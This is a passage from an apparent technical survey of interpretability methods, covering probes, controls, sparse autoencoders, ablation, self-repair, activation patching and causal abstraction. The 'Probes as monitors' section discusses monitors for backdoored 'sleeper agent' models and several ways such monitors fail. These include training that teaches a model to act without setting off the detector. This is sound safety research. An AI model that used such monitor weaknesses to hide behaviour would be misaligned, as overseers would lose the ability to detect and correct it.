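The large hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, but it also let the probe memorise random tags almost as well as it predicted real ones. The probe's 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably help.

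Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would explain the probe's higher accuracy there even if that layer does not represent grammar better.

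Later researchers questioned whether a control task measures the probe alone. A probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activations reveal which word is present, so control accuracy also depends on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model to supply the tags. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, about 20 points less than on real ones. By the usual measure, it would have been the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

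Voita and Titov proposed another approach in 2020, measuring how easily a probe extracts a property. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues explain that a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can recover it. They still recommend control tasks, which researchers now adapt to whatever shortcut they suspect a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position.

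To check that the probes weren't relying on position alone, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful clue. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is the same calculation as choice probability. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. This control rules out position alone as the explanation, but not other shortcuts.

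### Probes on random networks

Another baseline is an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's basic word representations through one and trained a linear probe on the output. The probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the two probes relied on different information. Accuracy alone would make it seem that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

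Méloux and colleagues replaced all the weights of BERT, another language model from 2018, with random numbers. They then fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. Several principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also classified the reviews better than chance in cross-validation.

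They present this as an artificial counterpart of the dead salmon, but the fish's brain took in nothing from the photographs, whereas a random network does receive the words. It turns each word into its own fixed, arbitrary pattern, and a probe can learn which patterns tend to accompany praise. Some of the decodable sentiment may therefore be real information about the input, though it does not come from anything BERT had learned.

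Méloux and colleagues propose a test for that mistake. The researcher trains the same probe on B random versions of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 random versions of the network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer of the trained network must beat all 20 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

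They first applied the test to sentiment, this time with 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, every layer again did much better than a simple baseline, but only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The random versions of this model kept its trained word representations, which already contained some geographical information, but the final layers of the trained model still did better than the random versions.

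If a layer fails this test, training has not made the property detectably easier to decode, but the layer may still contain the information. With so few random networks, the test could also miss a modest benefit from training, and the trained BERT's advantage on sentiment did grow towards its later layers.

### When the network does not need the information

Even a perfectly controlled probe can find information that the network's task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by making a property useless for the task. They trained networks to classify whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One network was trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense was the same in every example and could not help with the task. They trained a second network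 on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both networks for tense using new sentences. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

| Property | Probe accuracy, property constant in training | Probe accuracy, property varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Number of the subject | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Number of the object | 75.5% | 76.1% |

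Chance was 50%. These figures are for one of four network designs, but the results for the other three were similar. Memorising words cannot explain the results, because the words that revealed the property in the probe's training data did not appear in its test data.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word representations, which an earlier system had learned from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word representations, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

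In a further experiment, the network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Although c was irrelevant to the answer, a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, perhaps because they had less capacity to store it.

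These experiments show that a network can carry information that is useless for its training task, but they do not quite show that this information has no effect on the network's output. A network trained only on the past tense might still respond to the present tense in some arbitrary way, and testing this would require changing the tense signal inside the network.

Ravichander and colleagues used network designs that predate the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Researchers have since found similar gaps in transformers, this time by intervening. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that divide an image into patches and count the objects in it. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the patches that contained objects, but those patches had no causal influence on the answer. The network takes its answer from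 a separate summary position, and the patches no longer seemed to pass the count to it.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a related case in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. Interventions had their largest effect at layer 5, but this could not be predicted from the probe's accuracy, which was perfect at all 32 layers.

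### Why better controls do not establish use

Control tasks and random networks help address the concern that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading out what the network had learned. They cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds, because they change only the probe, its labels or the network used for comparison, and their results do not depend on what the network computes after the probed layer.

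If an engineer cuts every connection leading out of a group of units, the units still receive the same inputs, so their activations don't change. A probe on them will have the same accuracy, selectivity, and advantage over a random network, even though the units can no longer affect the output. No improvement to the probe could detect the cut. Unit B in the toy system was in this position.

### Features named after their inputs

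Probes find only what researchers look for. *Sparse autoencoders* are a popular alternative in which the researcher doesn't choose the properties in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k,

where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. There may be many thousands of features, but training pushes most of the strengths to zero on any one input. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and gives it a name, such as "legal language".

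This is correlational evidence, like a tuning curve. Joshi and colleagues note that a good description predicts when a feature will be active on new text but does not confirm what the feature does. The name may also be wrong, since a feature that is active on contracts could be responding to legal language, long sentences or formal vocabulary. Heap and others (2025), cited by Méloux and colleagues, found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truthfulness probe into features and found that the ones the probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with the ones the model's answer was most sensitive to.

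### What a probe can contribute

Probes take little compute, and researchers can use them to search a whole network for places where an intervention might be informative. Barez and colleagues consider probes most useful for generating hypotheses. Ivanova and colleagues add that a probe can identify the pattern of activity linked to a property, which researchers can then remove or alter to see whether behaviour changes.

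Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's negative result may be more informative than a positive one. As in the retina example, if every route from input to output passes through a layer, and even the best possible probe cannot recover a property from that whole layer, then no later stage can recover it either.

Arguing that a network lacks some information requires a powerful probe and plenty of training data. If a linear probe fails, the property may still be present in a form that the network's own nonlinear layers can read. A probe that examines one word's activations can also miss information stored at another word. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against inferring from low accuracy that a property is absent. In the middle layers of the counting networks, for example, patches containing objects influenced the answer although a linear probe could barely read the count from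 them. When a probe succeeds, however, a simple one gives more convincing evidence than a powerful one that the network has made the information easy to read.

### Probes as monitors

A probe can be used to monitor for dangerous behaviour if its signal reliably accompanies that behaviour, even if the signal plays no part in causing it. A doctor can diagnose Alzheimer's disease from a reliable marker in the same way.

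Barez and colleagues describe an example by MacDiarmid and others from 2024. The monitored models were "sleeper agents", which researchers had deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, such as a sign that the year was 2024. To build a detector, MacDiarmid and colleagues used pairs of short exchanges in which the model was asked, for instance, whether it was doing something dangerous, with "yes" as the answer in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other:

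u = average h for "yes" − average h for "no".

The detector's score for a new prompt is the dot product h · u. This score separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, although the detector was built without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this success to a large difference between the two groups of activations, which would make them separable along many directions. The result is therefore weak evidence that u represents danger. Harmful behaviour that arose without deliberate training also might not stand out as clearly.

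Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If it catches 99% of dangerous responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one response in 10,000 is dangerous, only about 1% of its alarms are genuine.

The more basic danger is that the correlation changes after deployment. In the toy system, a monitor that reads B predicts the output correctly 82.6% of the time, because the stimulus drives both B and A. The monitor's accuracy drops to 50% if new conditions cut B off from the stimulus, and to 17.4% if they reverse B's response, even though the system's output is unaffected. A monitor that reads A would remain accurate in both cases, because A determines the output. Causal evidence is therefore useful even to someone who only wants to predict, because it helps to show which correlations are likely to survive a change in conditions.

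Real monitors could fail in the same way if, for example, harmful and harmless prompts differed in format during testing but not in use. Tiwari and colleagues cite work in which highly accurate probes had relied on the format of the task. Monitors could also fail when the model changes. Barez and colleagues report that a probe trained at one stage of a network's training works less well at another, partly because the directions that represent features drift. Further training that penalised a model for setting off the monitor might also teach it to produce the same behaviour without the signal the monitor detects. These are reasons to expect failures, though they don't show how often monitors fail in use. The absence of an alert is therefore poor evidence of safety on unfamiliar inputs, and developers need to test the monitor again whenever they update the model.

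## Ablation in artificial networks

Ablation, unlike probing, tests whether a network depends on one of its components. A researcher removes the component's contribution while the network is running and measures how much the output changes. Ablation is the closest equivalent to a brain lesion and can mislead in some of the same ways.

### Measuring the effect

Most of the recent experiments use transformers, which process text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, and an *MLP*, a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum, the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the network rescales this sum and converts it into *logits*, one score for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

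To ablate an attention head, a researcher first runs an input x normally and records some measure of the output, y. She then runs x again, but replaces the head's activation h with a substitute h̃ as soon as the network has computed it. Later layers continue from the altered activation. The effect is

effect = y(x | do(h = h̃)) − y(x),

usually averaged over many inputs.

The measured effect of an ablation depends on the metric. If the correct token has a logit of 12 and the next-highest token has 9, an ablation that lowers the correct token's logit to 10 and leaves the others unchanged has a clear effect on the logit but none on accuracy, because the correct token still ranks first.

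### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The substitute can be zero, the component's average activation over a dataset, or its activation on another input (*resample ablation*). Suppose a unit's activation is 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular, and that plural and singular subjects are equally common. A later unit subtracts 10, and the network outputs "are" if the result is positive and "is" if it is negative.

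| Ablation | Value of the unit | Value of the later unit | Choice of verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 11 | −1 or +1 | Always correct |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | Always "is" |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | No preference |
| Resample, from a random sentence | 9 or 11 | −1 or +1 | Correct half the time |

Zero ablation removes both the information about number and the constant 10 that the later unit relies on, whereas mean ablation removes only the information. Without the constant, the later unit takes a value ten times as large as any it has in normal use. The model then gets every singular sentence right and every plural one wrong, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the ablated unit only handles plurals.

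Resample ablation removes only the information that differs between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can reveal components that process which person is named, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country, because both prompts require a country. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer such swaps to zero or mean ablation, partly because swaps tend to keep activations closer to normal.

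Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for units that are normally zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, for which zero is a natural substitute. For other units, even the mean may be a value the unit never takes, like the 10 in the table.

### Activations outside the normal range

Resampling can also create unnatural states, because activations that are each normal may never occur together. Suppose the joint activations of two units always lie within 1 of the origin. One input produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Copying the first unit's activation from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that exhaustive swapping of this kind must eventually produce activations outside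 the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the units' axes.

In measurements on real language models, three common methods all shifted activations further than natural variation would explain. One adds the average difference in activations between two groups of inputs, one replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and one swaps learned directions between runs.

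Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which inputs of class A activate one of two units and inputs of class B activate neither. Adding the average difference between the classes made the network classify every B input as A. For one of the two B inputs, however, the only active unit was a third one that no natural input of either class activates, so the correct output was not evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

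To find out how often this affects conclusions, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two common measures of how far an altered activation is from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway. This may be because the pathways allowed small, normal-looking changes to alter the model's choice.

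Liu and Chen got better results by restricting later units to the range they occupy in normal runs with the same output, then checking how much of the decision remained. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on units outside that range. The exception was a search for directions that would change the answer, which they ran after excluding the most obvious directions carrying the normal signal. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of this search's successes on subject–verb agreement seemed to depend on out-of-range activity.

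The 0.8% figure is reassuring only about some failures. The test caught 80 to 94% of planted cases in which individual units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of units was abnormal. The interventions replaced or shifted activations but never deleted them, so the result also does not show that zero ablation is safe.

### Redundancy and the Shapley value

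Ablating one component at a time can fail to show that a component matters, even if every substitute is natural. Suppose an output y is 1 if a or b is on, and both are on. Ablating either one alone doesn't change y, because the other is enough to keep it at 1. Ablating both changes y to 0.

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides the credit by averaging over every order in which one could remove the components. If a goes first, its removal costs nothing and the later removal of b costs 1. If b goes first, the costs are reversed. Each component therefore gets a credit of one half. For n components, the general formula is

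φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where v(S) is the performance when only the components in S work, the sum runs over all n! orders R, and S contains the components that come before i in that order. The formula describes adding components instead of removing them, which gives the same average. The values of all the components add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with nothing working.

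A Shapley value doesn't show how components combine. If y required both a and b, each would again get a value of one half, although ablating either would turn y off. To tell these cases apart, one can take the joint value of a pair and subtract the value of each member when the other is absent. A negative result indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates that the components depend on each other.

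| | y = a OR b | y = a AND b |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating a alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from ablating both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |

### Lesioning a network that plays a game

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied both approaches to a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that played the arcade game Space Invaders. They had developed the network's wiring with an evolutionary algorithm. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play.

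First they cut each neuron and connection, one at a time. Cutting a connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. Yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no harm.

Neuron 0 was the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Cutting only the inhibitory connection made neuron 0 overactive, and the player froze. Cutting the excitatory connection as well restored performance. Neuroscientists call this a *paradoxical lesion effect* and first described it in cats whose vision improved after a second lesion.

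Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values. The 51 connections alone allow about 2 quadrillion combinations of lesions, so they sampled 1,000 orders of removal. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most important, and the connection from −4 to 0 had a large negative value, meaning it tended to worsen performance. They also measured interaction and found that this connection and the inhibitory one were the most interdependent pair.

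The single lesions that most reduced the score also caused the largest changes in the correlations between neurons. This agreement had seemed to support the single-lesion results, but both measures came from those same lesions, so neither could have revealed the interaction.

Rankings from single and multiple lesions seem to measure different things, although Fakhar and Hilgetag regard the ranking from multiple lesions as more accurate. The Shapley value of neuron 0 averages its contribution over many damaged networks, but the otherwise intact network plays just as well without it. They acknowledge that the value also doesn't show what computation a neuron performs. They explained the effect by examining the activity of the few neurons involved.

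### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller attributes these difficulties to the definition of a cause that ablation relies on, in which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Philosophers have long known of cases where this definition fails.

In *overdetermination*, two sufficient causes act at once, as when two children throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if either rock alone had been absent, so neither passes the test. The OR example has this structure. In *preemption*, one rock breaks the bottle first, and the other would have broken it otherwise. The backup route in the earlier toy system worked this way, with B taking over only when A was silent. A researcher can find such a backup by ablating the main component and then testing the others again.

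Dependence is also not always transitive, so an effect may not depend on every earlier step that led to it. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who survives by ducking. The hiker ducked because of the boulder, but would have survived without it. Similarly, ablating a component may leave the output unchanged even if that component strongly affects a second component that affects the output.

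This can leave an explanation incomplete, as Mueller shows using an analysis by Marks and colleagues of how a small language model, Pythia-70M, continues a numbered list. They had found a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained how this feature arose. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's activation as the measure instead of the model's next token, and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, and then for increasing sequences.

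It is uncertain how much overdetermination matters in practice. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects often add up, so ablating any one component still makes a measurable difference. But preemption is well documented.

### Self-repair in language models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablation had smaller effects than expected in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers. The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport a certain athlete played. For each attention and MLP layer, they compared the *direct effect*, the amount that the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with the *total effect*, the change in that logit when they resampled the layer's output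 and let later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect because later layers compensated. Without compensation, one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of information. After the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, lowered it less. Attention did more of the compensating after ablations in early layers, and MLPs did nearly all of it after ablations at layer 23.

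These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Other researchers had suspected that such backups develop because of dropout, but McGrath and colleagues had trained their model without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when they ablated individual attention heads, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text and several families of models. They define

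self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

Some self-repair occurred even when no attention head or MLP came after the ablated head. The cause was the final rescaling, which divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds,

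change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution. If S/S′ is 1.04, the logit rises by 0.08, which makes a helpful head look harmful. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises after zero ablation of a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. They estimate that rescaling compensates for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure imprecise. To reduce the problem, they suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed.

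Part of the self-repair came from small sets of MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was strongest.

Many of these neurons normally counteract the head and do so less once it is ablated, so they were not backups. For example, if a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. That drop accurately measures the head's net effect in normal use. If another head takes over instead, a drop of 0.3 understates how much the intact network relied on the first head. Both cases can produce the same drop, so a researcher also has to look at how later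 components change.

Components often oppose each other in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of seven model families. When they intervened on a layer, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction. Some apparent self-repair may therefore be the ordinary response of a layer that has less to correct. This cannot explain all of it, because Rushing and Nanda observed self-repair in GPT-2, where Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern.

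### Comparison with brain lesions

A researcher can remove exactly one component of an artificial network and then restore it, which avoids many practical problems of lesion studies. She can also hold all later components at their normal activations, which isolates the component's direct effect on the output and has no real equivalent in a brain.

Compensation still occurs within a single pass through the network. The weights are the same before and after the ablation, so learning cannot explain it. In Jeurissen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, monkeys recovered from LIP inactivation over hundreds of trials. If brains also have backup routes that respond as quickly as those in language models, compensation in Katz and colleagues' experiment could have been complete from the first trial, so the lack of gradual recovery does not rule it out.

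### Interpreting large, small and absent effects

If ablating a component has a large effect, the component is causally relevant to the chosen measure, on the inputs tested and with the substitute used. If the effect appears with zero ablation but not with mean or resample ablation, the network may depend only on the component's constant contribution, or the abnormal value of zero may have disrupted later layers. Even a large effect with every substitute does not show what causal role the component plays.

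If ablating a component changes the output little while the rest of the network is free to respond, the component may contribute little, share its work with others, have a backup, or cause other components to counteract it, which they stop doing when it is ablated. Comparing its direct and total effects helps to separate these possibilities, as does ablating it together with the components that respond. Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is usually incomplete, so researchers can often still find the most important components. Components near the cut-off for importance are easier to misclassify.

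If ablating a component has no effect, the network can produce the same output without it under those conditions. The component may still be active and used when the network runs normally, even if it is a unit that responds to only one concept. An average effect of zero can also hide gains on some inputs and losses on others. The evidence that a component is irrelevant is stronger if the output stays the same on varied individual inputs, when the component's activation is replaced with naturally occurring values, and after the researcher also ablates the likely backups.

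## Activation patching and interchange interventions

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. *Activation patching* does the same, but the researcher chooses two inputs that differ in a known respect and may copy activations in either direction. The result shows which components carry the effect of that difference to the output.

### Running a patching experiment

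Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know which components recall the location. She proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the *clean* prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a *corrupted* prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value and let the later layers continue from there.
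4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards "Rome", then repeat for the other components.

A common measure is the logit difference (LD), which here is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

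If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after patching, the effect is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, which means that patching this one component closes three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

Like resample ablation, patching tests a narrower claim than deletion, because it changes only what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example about the Colosseum, swapping with "The Louvre is in" tests for the landmark, the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" tests for the language, and replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" tests for which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

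### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can disagree, as they do when a component C depends on A and B:

| Circuit | Copy clean A into the corrupted run | Copy corrupted A into the clean run |
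|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | No effect, because B is still off | Behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | Behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still on |

A researcher who copies in clean activations one component at a time will therefore miss parts that only work together, and one who copies in corrupted activations this way will miss parts that can replace each other.

Restoring one component can also be sufficient to recover an output that depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize" because that activation already includes the head's contribution. Restoring only the head does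 nothing. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run shows that the head matters too.

### Direct and indirect effects

A component can affect the output directly or by changing later components. *Causal mediation analysis*, which Vig and colleagues applied to language models in 2020, separates the direct effect from the *indirect effect*, the part that passes through a chosen intermediate component.

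Suppose patching component A changes the output, and so does patching a later component B. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B also amplifies its signal. Ordinary patching can give the same result in both cases. In *path patching*, the researcher changes A's activation only in the input to one chosen receiver, while the other components receive the original. If she patches only the direct path from A to the output, the output will change in the second case but not in the first.

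### A circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to find a *circuit*, a set of connected components responsible for a behaviour. The study examined how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

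Their corrupted sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. They worked backwards from the output. First they looked for heads with a strong direct effect on the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Signal that "John" has appeared before, and where |
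| Previous token heads | Tell the next position which token came before it |
| Induction heads | Use that information to signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover heads (3) | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

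Wang and colleagues also tested what these heads do. An attention head divides its attention among the tokens it can read and takes information from each in proportion to its share. On average, the name movers gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

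They also tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on which name is repeated or where that name first appeared. Replacing these heads' outputs with ones that carried altered position information lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The heads therefore seem to pass on mainly where the name first appeared.

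The researchers discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. In the intact model, only four of the eight backup heads closely resembled name movers.

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, a measure they call *faithfulness*, but a smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads was about as faithful. A stricter test, *completeness*, requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike when both lose the same heads. They behaved alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, so the circuit does not account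 for everything in the model that can perform the task. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which the researchers kept intact. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could not do the task.

The circuit did help predict a mistake by the model. If the model finds the answer by excluding a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this example without knowing the circuit.

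### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention* is an activation patch used to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher matches each of the algorithm's internal variables to a part of the network, makes the same swap in both, and checks whether their outputs agree.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x + y + z, and a researcher thinks that one layer holds the partial sum x + y. She runs the network on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, but replaces that layer's activation with its value from a run on (4, 5, 9), where the answer is 18. If she is right, the network should output 12, which is the partial sum 9 from the second run plus the 3 from the first.

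| What the layer holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| y + z | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| x + y + z | 18 |

In each case the output changes from 6, so an ordinary patching experiment would show an effect, but only an output of 12 supports the proposed role. An interchange intervention can therefore contradict a claim about what a part does even if the part affects the output.

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with four possible inputs and two internal variables, which allow 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 swaps. The network answers all four inputs correctly, but its output differs from the algorithm's for six of the swaps, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

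A high score can also be misleading if most swaps should not change the answer. If 80% should not, a part with no connection to the output scores 80%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this by reporting success only on swaps that should change the answer.

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if interventions on its variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines this relation formally and uses interchange intervention accuracy to measure how closely a network approximates it. Perfect agreement is uncommon in practice.

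The variable may not correspond to any single neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which trains a set of directions so that swapping the activations along them produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. For one direction v of length 1, the swap is

h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v,

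which leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. In a small network, the method found directions with 100% accuracy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended it to Alpaca, a much larger language model, with accuracies of around 85% even on inputs unlike those used in the search.

Researchers still use the score to judge how well an algorithm describes a network, as in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). But a high score is weaker evidence when the search allows very flexible mappings between the two, since Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently expressive mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

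### How corruption and metric change the result

In an influential experiment on how language models recall facts, Meng and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the representation of a prompt's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restored some of the original activations. Researchers often call this version of patching *causal tracing*. Restoring MLP activations had the strongest effect in the early-to-middle layers, which suggested that these layers retrieve the fact.

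Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, corrupting the subject either with noise or by replacing it with a similar one. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was not prominent with replacement. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers they restored together.

The two methods also identified different heads when Zhang and Nanda looked for the circuit in GPT-2 small. With logit difference as the metric, each method found only one of the three name movers. With noise, one head that normally helps to detect repeated names looked harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing, but they call their evidence tentative. Replacement gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks, so they don't claim that noise always exaggerates.

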